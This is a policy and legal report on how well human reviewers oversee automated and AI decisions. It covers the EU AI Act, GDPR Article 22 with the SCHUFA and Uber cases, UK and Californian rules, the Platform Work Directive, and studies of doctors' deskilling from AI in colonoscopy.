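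A vague duty can also be made clearer without lowering it. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a brief for the European think tank Interface, proposes three levels of literacy, depending on how much a person's work involves AI and how serious the consequences are. Everyone in an organisation would learn the basics, people who use AI in their jobs would learn how their particular systems fail, and those who operate or oversee high-risk systems would undergo a documented competence assessment, which the organisation would review at least once a year or when the system changed. The bakery would therefore have to do much less for its staff than the bank would, which largely answers the objection about different firms.

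### What the EU and its member states must now do

The Commission and member states must support firms' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized firms. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply on the AI Act's online information platform. The Board must adopt recommendations, including common objectives, that take account of European competence frameworks. Article 4 sets no deadline for these duties.

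The Commission already had questions and answers from 2025, and the revised web edition of the Interface brief lists an update on 27 July 2026, the day the new version took effect. The Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* also describes an online repository of more than 40 literacy initiatives from companies and public bodies. A firm that copies one of them is not presumed to comply with Article 4. The Commission has since added search filters and a summary analysis, according to its *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*.

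Two general frameworks are also available, and the regulation's preamble mentions both as possible references. The Digital Competence Framework for Citizens, or DigComp, covers AI throughout its 21 digital competences. The other, which the European Commission (2026) presented to teachers in June, is for primary and secondary schools. Neither is a guide to overseeing AI in a particular job. The Board does not appear to have adopted its recommendations yet.

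Finland launched a free basic AI course, Elements of AI, in 2018, long before the duty existed. The course has had more than two million enrolments worldwide, according to Interface. A course of this kind can help a small firm meet Article 4 at little cost, though the firm must still consider the systems its own staff use.

### What training firms have given

AI use at work is spreading quickly. Velasco and colleagues cite Eurostat figures showing that 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. Among large businesses, the share was 55 per cent. They also cite a Commission survey in which nearly a quarter of European workers used AI for work tasks.

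The employer survey they cite on training is less informative because it measures intentions. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, 77 per cent of firms planned to retrain staff or improve their skills so they could work alongside AI. The figure does not show how many did so, or whether the training covered errors as well as ways to work faster.

The Commission's repository comes closer to a record of the training firms actually gave. It covers organisations of every size, some with separate programmes for developers, administrators and legal staff. But it is a poor basis for estimating what a typical firm does. The Commission collected the first examples between December 2024 and February 2025 from organisations that had signed its voluntary AI Pact, then opened a second survey to any interested organisation. Firms with little training to describe had little reason to respond. The Commission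 checked entries for transparency and reliability but did not evaluate the programmes.

Velasco and colleagues argue that corporate training aims mainly at productivity, while the law is about whether people understand how systems fail and cause harm. They do not break down course content to support this, but the claim fits employers' commercial incentives. Someone can become very good at using a chatbot to draft credit reports without learning to check whether the income listed in them is real.

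Their stronger claim is that no published evidence shows that any literacy programme, public or private, does what the original Article 4 required. The revised web edition omits that sentence but still calls for validated ways to measure whether training improves understanding. Both editions cite a 2024 systematic review, which found that the validated literacy scales were designed for students and the general population. Few had undergone more than basic validity checks, and none had been tested across cultures. The programmes may therefore work better than anyone can currently show. Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates for now, because certificates without a sound test would make untested courses look rigorous.

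### Whether literacy could supply reviewers

Suppose the bank's software recommends refusing a loan to a self-employed carpenter because her annual profit fell from €62,000 to €20,000. Her accounts show that she spent €42,000 on flood repairs. A loan officer would see that this was a one-off cost and that the business otherwise earned as much as before. A colleague who has completed an excellent AI literacy course would know to check the evidence because the software can make mistakes, but might read the accounts and still agree with the refusal.

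Similarly, a hospital administrator can learn in an afternoon that diagnostic software sometimes misses tumours, but learning to recognise a tumour on a scan takes years of medical training.

A reviewer cannot tell from a general warning which outputs are wrong. If 5 of the software's 100 loan recommendations are wrong and the bank employee overturns 20 at random, she can expect to correct one error and reverse 19 sound recommendations, which would do more harm than approving everything.

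Literacy could still help a small number of experts cover more cases. Suppose the employee's course teaches her that this software handles self-employed applicants badly. Suppose also that 25 of the 100 applicants are self-employed, including four of the five with wrong recommendations. She can send those 25 files to the loan officer, who can then find four of the errors with a quarter of the work. The fifth error gets through, and the bank still needs a loan officer. It also needed someone who understood lending to discover where the software fails, and would need that person again after an update.

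Experts need some AI literacy too. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may check every calculation in an AI-written summary but not suspect that the software invented one of the income figures, an error she has rarely seen in colleagues' work.

But the two kinds of knowledge are separate. According to the Commission's questions and answers, people with a degree or experience in AI development will normally count as AI literate without further training, depending on the tool and their qualifications. A software engineer could therefore satisfy Article 4 without being able to read a set of accounts. Even the top level proposed by Velasco and colleagues is mainly about monitoring the system, recognising malfunctions and bias, and knowing when to intervene. It does not expressly require an overseer of credit scores to know about lending.

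### Why the competence requirement survived

The legislators postponed Article 26(2), which requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but did not otherwise change it. The Commission stated in its memorandum that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain. In its February draft, the presidency specified that the change to Article 4 "in no way affects" duties to ensure training and competence, and gave Article 26(2) as an example. The final preamble omits this reassurance, perhaps because firms kept a literacy duty of their own, but the omission does not change Article 26(2).

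Scope probably explains most of the difference in treatment. The Commission objected to a duty that applied to every firm using AI, however minor the use. Article 26(2) covers only high-risk systems. The bakery has none, while the bank's credit scoring can decide whether someone gets a loan. Removing the competence requirement would also have left the provider building controls for an overseer who might not know when to use them.

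However, "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) is no more precise than "a sufficient level of AI literacy" in Article 4. If Article 4's undefined standard was too uncertain for firms to follow, the bank can make the same complaint about Article 26(2).

Until the postponed Article 26(2) starts to apply, the weakened Article 4 is the only applicable general rule in the AI Act on what the bank's overseers must know, and an overseer can satisfy it without knowing anything about lending. According to its memorandum, the Commission is preparing guidelines on the obligations of deployers of high-risk systems. These could specify how much an overseer must know about the subject as well as the software.

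## Human intervention in automated decisions under GDPR Article 22

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started, but EU data protection law has restricted some fully automated decisions since May 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, whether or not the software counts as AI. A firm can avoid Article 22 by having a human take part in the decision. If it automates the decision fully on one of the permitted grounds, it must usually let the person affected reach a human afterwards. The article does not specify what either human has to know.

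### Involvement before the decision and intervention after it

Suppose a ride-hailing platform's fraud software flags a driver for taking long detours to inflate his fares, when he actually took them because the city had closed a bridge. If the software suspends his account without human involvement, he loses his income from the platform. Article 22(1) gives him the right not to be subject to such a decision. The platform can avoid the article by having an employee examine the flag and decide for herself whether to suspend him before any suspension takes effect.

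Paragraph 2 permits full automation if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises full automation must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information.

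ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls review before a decision "human involvement" and review after a complaint "human intervention", and warns firms not to confuse them. The employee who checks the flag before the decision sees only a GPS trace and a score, and has to think of a road closure without prompting. The employee who handles the complaint can read the driver's explanation and look up the bridge. The first reviewer therefore needs more knowledge to catch the same error, and has to apply it to every flagged driver.

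### The source of "authority and competence"

The phrase "authority and competence", which lawyers often use to describe the reviewer Article 22 requires, comes from guidelines rather than the article itself. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, published the guidelines in 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), then endorsed them. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. In a 2019 post, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also attributed the phrase to guidance that it and the EDPB had published.

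In EU legal usage, "competence" often means the power to act, so "authority and competence to change the decision" could be naming the same thing twice. The guidelines' passage on later intervention uses "authority and capability", which fits skill better. Neither passage mentions experience, tests or knowledge of the field. The ICO's early advice on training was a little more specific. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), reviewers should learn a healthy scepticism of the system's output and get a sense of how often it could be wrong. Like AI literacy, this would make reviewers more careful but wouldn't show them which flags are wrong.

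There is a good argument for reading a competence requirement into Article 22 anyway. If the employee cannot judge the flag, the decision is in substance solely automated, and a firm could otherwise escape the rule by paying someone to approve flags they don't understand. The counter-argument is that "solely" has a plain meaning, and that a firm needs to know in advance whether the law covers its process, which is hard to know if the answer depends on how well one employee understood one GPS trace. A partial solution is to assess the review process, including whom the firm selects as reviewers, how it trains them and how long they get for each case. The courts have moved in this direction, though they have said very little about reviewers' skill.

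### SCHUFA and the Amsterdam rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

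The Court held that SCHUFA made an automated decision by producing the score, where the bank "draws strongly" on it. The referring court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If producing the score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. They described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

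The judgment's test is how far the outcome depends on the score. It does not discuss what the bank's staff knew. A loan officer who often departs from the score might therefore take the decision out of Article 22 even if they are ignorant, while an experienced officer who always follows it would not. An authority can apply this test to a bank's records without examining any staff, but those records, like any override rate, are weak evidence of how well the staff judge.

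The ruling also complicates the right to human intervention after a decision, which Article 22 requires the organisation responsible for the automated decision to provide. If that is the credit agency, the reviewer probably understands the scoring model but may know nothing about the loan. A loan officer at the bank has the opposite problem. A competent review would need both kinds of knowledge, and the Court did not have to decide how to combine them.

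The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to addressing the reviewer's knowledge in rulings of 4 April 2023 on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one case, Uber had dismissed drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said a specialised risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. It noted that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge, and concluded that there was too little evidence of real human intervention.

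This is the most useful judicial statement on the subject, but it is a finding about evidence. Uber had the information about its own employees and was required to produce it, so its failure to do so counted against it. The court did not specify what qualifications would have been enough. A future defendant could submit job descriptions and training records, and a court would then have to decide whether they prove that an employee can distinguish fraud from the effects of a closed bridge.

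The Ola case was mainly about drivers' access to information about the company's systems. Ola used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles to allocate work, and the court required it to give drivers meaningful information about how it used these scores and profiles in automated decisions. The court did not set a standard for what a reviewer must know.

### The 2026 fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation took to the French regulator. The AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the violations took place between 2018 and 2022 and concerned automated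 decisions and the information Uber gave drivers about them.

Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority classed these deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

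Uber denies part of this, saying it never automated a permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company described the fraud suspensions as usually brief and called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and covers only one year, so it does little to show how many drivers the fraud software suspended over the whole period. Uber also told Vimal (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, that it had dropped the policies years ago. It has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

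The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). The legal maximum is 4 per cent. The site also reports that nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced by May 2026 had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Uber could therefore eventually pay much less.

The authority penalised the absence of a human reviewer, so it did not have to decide whether a reviewer had known enough. Absence is much easier to prove than incompetence, since a log that shows a flag and a suspension both at 14:02 needs little interpretation. To prove incompetence, the authority would need a sample of past cases, an agreed right answer for each, and some evidence that a better reviewer would have reached it.

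The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A company could satisfy the literal wording of this press statement by hiring people to look at decisions. The Amsterdam ruling of 2023 suggests this would fail in court if the company could not show what those people knew and did. But a company comparing the two cases can still see that the very large penalty was for the process with no human involved.

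The appeal may bring the quality of human review back into the case. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts a dispute over the line between a system that refers a case to a person and one whose recommendation is in effect the decision. If Uber proves that employees handled the permanent deactivations, the judges may have to examine what those employees did. If Uber loses because nobody handled them, the question of reviewers' competence will stay open.

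### The UK's new articles and draft guidance

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a permissive system with safeguards. Firms may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted.

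The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the statute now includes the word "meaningful" but not "competent". Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, and these could in principle specify a reviewer's qualifications.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a person meaningfully involved in a decision should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". They should also have authority to alter the decision, consider the relevant data, and act before the decision applies to anyone. They should do this for every decision about a person, so spot checks are insufficient. The parallel list for people who intervene after a decision omits "logic", although they are the ones who must answer a driver who asks why the software flagged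 him as suspicious.

Both lists are about understanding the system, so a platform could meet this criterion by training its staff thoroughly on the fraud model, without teaching them anything about roads or driving. The section on intervention adds that firms should arrange for someone "suitably qualified", which could include knowledge of the field, but the draft does not explain the term. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who reviews clocking-in data and issues a warning for lateness. The example does not mention the manager's training, perhaps because anyone can understand a record of late arrivals. It therefore does not show what training someone would need to review a disputed GPS trace or a credit model.

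The lists also use "should". Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. A firm that departs from a "should" may still have to justify doing so, but the draft does not present the training criterion as a legal rule in its own right.

The guidance is not final. The ICO opened its consultation on 31 March 2026 and later planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance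 will feed into a statutory code of practice, for which the regulator was collecting evidence until 20 November. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because the regulator takes it into account when enforcing the law.

The US privacy group EPIC criticises the draft for covering only an extremely narrow set of decisions, those with serious effects and no meaningful human involvement. The statute sets that limit, so the criticism applies to the statute rather than the draft. But the limit does weaken a competence rule, because a firm that convinces itself that its reviewers are meaningfully involved never applies the safeguards.

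### Dutch, Californian and EU platform rules

The Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft says assessors must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it. The second requirement is useful because it covers what assessors do as well as what their job descriptions allow. It also depends on competence, since an assessor must first recognise that a suspension is wrong.

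California put a knowledge requirement into binding regulations under its consumer privacy law. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without "human involvement". To count as involved, reviewers must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

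Here, unlike under Article 22, a process can fall under the law solely because its reviewer lacks the required knowledge. The business must then notify people before using the technology and usually let them opt out. The required knowledge is still modest, since an employee who knows that a fraud score of 90 means "investigate" can arguably interpret and use the score. Whether she must also know how to investigate depends on how strictly the regulator reads the duty to analyse other relevant information.

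The EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, goes furthest, although it applies only to digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Article 10 requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority for the role, including the authority to override the system. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing the job. Advisers in the Polish job centres needed such protection, because their managers sometimes discouraged overrides.

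A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This rule would cover both kinds of deactivation in the Uber case, including the short suspensions that the company considers minor. Workers can also request a review of the decision and ask for an explanation from a contact person, who must have the necessary competence.

| Rule | What the reviewer must know | Power to change the decision | Number of reviewers | Status in early December 2026 |
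|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Applies since 2018 |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | "Competence", undefined | Yes | Not specified | Non-binding |
| UK draft guidance | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Yes | Not specified | Not final by mid-November |
| California regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Yes | Not specified | In force, with existing users due to comply by 1 January 2027 |
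| Platform Work Directive | "Competence" for the role, undefined | Yes | "Sufficient" | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |

Only the directive makes the number of reviewers part of the duty. "Sufficient" is vague, but it gives an inspector a reason to ask for the number of cases, the minutes per case and the staff on shift. Those figures are easier to check than competence. A platform with 5 reviewers and enough work for 26 would struggle to defend itself, however qualified those reviewers were.

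### What firms can do when reviewers are scarce

Suppose the ride-hailing platform has five reviewers, its software flags 1,200 drivers a week, and a proper review, including a call to the driver, takes 45 minutes. Reviewing every case would take 900 hours a week, which would require 26 reviewers working 35 hours each. Where the Platform Work Directive does not apply, the platform has three ways to manage without hiring.

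The company can have the five reviewers approve everything, with just under nine minutes for each driver and no time for the call. Formally, this takes the process outside Article 22. The Amsterdam appeal court would probably find that Article 22 still applies, but a driver would have to sue first.

The ICO found evidence that recruitment tools did more than support decisions, although most employers had told it that this was their only role, because hiring managers reviewed the scores. In the ICO's case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those the tool marks green, and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. A competence requirement alone would not have helped the rejected candidates, because the manager already had the training and access to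 their answers but did not review them.

This finding casts doubt on surveys in which firms describe their own oversight. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 2 per cent reported no oversight. It also reports that 1 per cent of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and that many classify their systems as decision support instead. Some of these classifications are surely correct, but firms have a reason to call their systems decision support, because doing so avoids the safeguards. The employers in the recruitment study also seem to have believed that this label was accurate.

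The second option is to stop automating. The platform could have staff investigate suspicious trips from the beginning, but each investigation would probably take longer than 45 minutes, and the platform, already short of experts, would need even more of them. It could instead suspend drivers only after a passenger complains. That would require fewer experts but let more fraud through, and passengers would bear the losses.

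The third option is to rely on a legal ground for full automation and use the reviewers only for complaints. If a tenth of the flagged drivers contest their suspension, the platform has 120 reviews a week, or 90 hours of work. Three people can do that properly, and the platform has five. The scarce experts would work on cases where the driver has supplied new evidence, which is arguably a better use of their time than a quick look at all 1,200. This is the best argument for the UK's approach.

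The argument weakens if wrongly suspended drivers stay silent. Suppose the software is wrong in 15 per cent of cases, or 180 a week. Even if every complaint comes from a driver who did nothing wrong, at least 60 others get no review. Such silence is plausible. PPC Land reports that a survey by the Dutch authority found nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Review can also take months, since the UK draft gives a firm up to a month to act on a request and lets it add two more for a complex one. A rejected credit card applicant can perhaps wait that long, but a driver with no income may not be able to.

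In the EU, the legal ground is also harder to establish. Consent is doubtful where the person depends on the firm for work, because they may lose the job if they refuse. To rely on necessity for a contract, the firm must show that a less intrusive method would not work. The 2018 guidelines nevertheless let a firm cite a shortage of human time as support. In their example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first sifting them automatically, so full automation may be necessary. The same reasoning would favour a platform that could not find reviewers over one that had chosen to employ only five, but the guidelines give no method for telling them apart.

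National laws under the Platform Work Directive should remove the third option for account suspensions on labour platforms and make the first riskier, leaving platforms to hire more reviewers or suspend fewer people. Lenders and employers still have all three options.

The cost of reviewers has received little attention in the UK reform. The ICO's draft impact assessment estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111. It attributes most of the cost of handling people's requests to the legislation, and its table of impacts has no entry for recruiting or training reviewers.

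### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own relaxation of Article 22 on 19 November 2025, in a wider Digital Omnibus that is separate from the AI amendment adopted in 2026. The proposal would replace a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may make them. The conditions would still be contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but a firm could treat full automation as necessary even if a human could have made the same decision.

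In August 2026, PPC Land still described this as a proposal, and the existing Article 22 continued to apply. The site says the analysis of the Uber case would have been different under the new text. That is true of one step, because Uber could have argued necessity without explaining why its staff could not review the suspensions. It would still have had to connect automatic suspension to the performance of the contract. It would also have had to inform the drivers and offer them human intervention, because the proposal keeps the right to human intervention after a decision.

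A firm short of reviewers would gain the most, because it would no longer need to prove the shortage and could move its experts from checking decisions to answering complaints. Protection would then depend more on the person who handles the complaint. The only EU-wide standard for that person under Article 22 is "capability", a term the guidelines use but do not define.

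## Medical device rules and the clinician who uses AI

Medical device law in the EU and the US mainly regulates manufacturers. The manufacturer specifies who should use its product, and the regulator or certifier judges the product assuming that such a person will use it. When the product is AI that helps clinicians find disease, the intended user also reviews the AI's output.

Some software analyses the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether to remove the tissue. She also has to find any polyps the software misses, so she still needs to be able to search the bowel without its help.

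### The intended user in EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use. Under Annex I, they must consider the intended users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and the setting in which they will work. The instructions must state any special training or qualifications that users need. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent certifier called a notified body examines the manufacturer's evidence before the device goes on sale.

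The manufacturer of the polyp software could specify "doctors trained in colonoscopy" and nothing more. The regulation sets no minimum number of examinations or detection rate. National licensing rules and hospitals determine who may perform a colonoscopy, so the certificate depends on a qualification that neither the manufacturer nor the notified body checks in individual doctors.

This division of work makes some sense, because a manufacturer with 500 hospital customers can't test all their doctors and would have a commercial interest in passing them. But the doctors in its studies may be more skilled, or have practised more recently without AI, than those who use the software five years later.

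### The US exemption for software a professional can check

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the US definition of a medical device. Companies can sell such software without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- It is not for acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
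- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
- Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The polyp software fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it remains a device. Software that lists suitable cholesterol drugs from a patient's records can qualify for the exemption.

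FDA's current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding. It was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from 6 January. For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling state which professionals and patients the software is for and what data it needs. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the record. Developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can use this information.

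Software for a critical, urgent decision fails the guidance's fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems may therefore not be regulated as a device, while one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours still is. The FDA says urgency worsens automation bias because people have no time to consider other information.

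Two FDA changes in 2026 affect the reviewer. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency moved its test for urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. The agency also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

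The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) treats the revision as clarification rather than a fundamental shift towards deregulation. That seems right for the framework as a whole, but the single-recommendation policy requires more of the clinician. If the software shows a doctor one antibiotic instead of three to compare, she has to know enough to suspect that there are alternatives and then think of them herself.

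The fourth criterion covers what the software shows, and the guidance assumes that the professional can use that information. Suppose the antibiotic program displays a note that the record contains no kidney test. A doctor who knows that the drug accumulates in patients with weak kidneys would order the test first, but another doctor could read the note and prescribe the drug anyway. The software would qualify for the same regulatory treatment in both cases. Because the FDA would not have reviewed it before sale, the doctor might be the only person able to catch the error.

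### No later check on unaided skill

Neither the EU regulation nor the FDA guidance requires anyone to check, after a device is in use, that clinicians can still work without it. Manufacturers in the EU must monitor their devices on the market and report serious incidents, and US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These duties are poorly suited to detecting a loss of skill. If a doctor misses a polyp on a day when the software is off, the device has not malfunctioned, and perhaps nobody will connect the miss with the months she spent using it.

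The AI Act does not clearly fill this gap, since it sets no interval for retesting overseers. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that it also does not specify how to verify overseers' competence for periods when the AI is unavailable.

Other quality controls in medicine could help. Norway's endoscopy registry, Gastronet, records how often doctors find polyps of at least 5 millimetres, but if a hospital leaves the software on for every patient, this rate measures the doctor and the software together. US mammography law requires readers to interpret a minimum number of cases, but a case count does not test unaided skill either.

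### The colonoscopy study in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured how doctors' unaided polyp detection changed after their centres introduced AI. They studied four Polish centres (Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski) that began using polyp-detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

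The researchers looked back at diagnostic colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. That left 1,443 patients, 795 before and 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

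The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In this study the rate also included cancers. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. In examinations done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

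The patients had also changed. The share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 per cent, which should have raised the detection rate, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced.

The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The study provides little evidence that doctors missed more of the most serious growths, but it was too small to rule this out.

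The detection rate was 25.3 per cent in 734 patients on days when the software was on, compared with 22.4 per cent on days without it and 28.4 per cent before the software arrived. The software appears to help only in comparison with the days without it, although the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working alone. If so, some of the evidence for these devices is affected by the same loss of skill as the reviewers.

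### Whether the doctors lost skill

AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objects that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once examinations with AI are included, which might have left doctors tired or rushed. But Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than these figures suggest, but the suspension may also have changed which patients they saw.

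The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they had lost skill. A doctor who hurried would find fewer adenomas even if she were as skilled as before. Seasonal variation is another possible explanation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning that found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

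Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. A more ordinary three months often follows an unusually good three months, whether or not a hospital buys new software. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain why the rate fell at all four centres, though the size of the fall varied greatly.

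Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation, "skill reallocation". When software reliably searches for polyps, doctors may practise searching less and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

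It matters to the hospital, though not to a patient examined without AI, whether the doctor has forgotten how to search or has got out of the habit. A habit might return after a reminder or a few days without the software, while a lost skill would need retraining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend two measures that device law does not require: scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits would at least show a hospital whether it had a problem.

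In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. That description is fair, because the study is good evidence that detection without AI fell at these centres but much weaker evidence that AI caused the fall.

### Later studies in colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

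| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps more often than at the start, and three found them less often.

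This is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would need to work well without it as soon as it failed.

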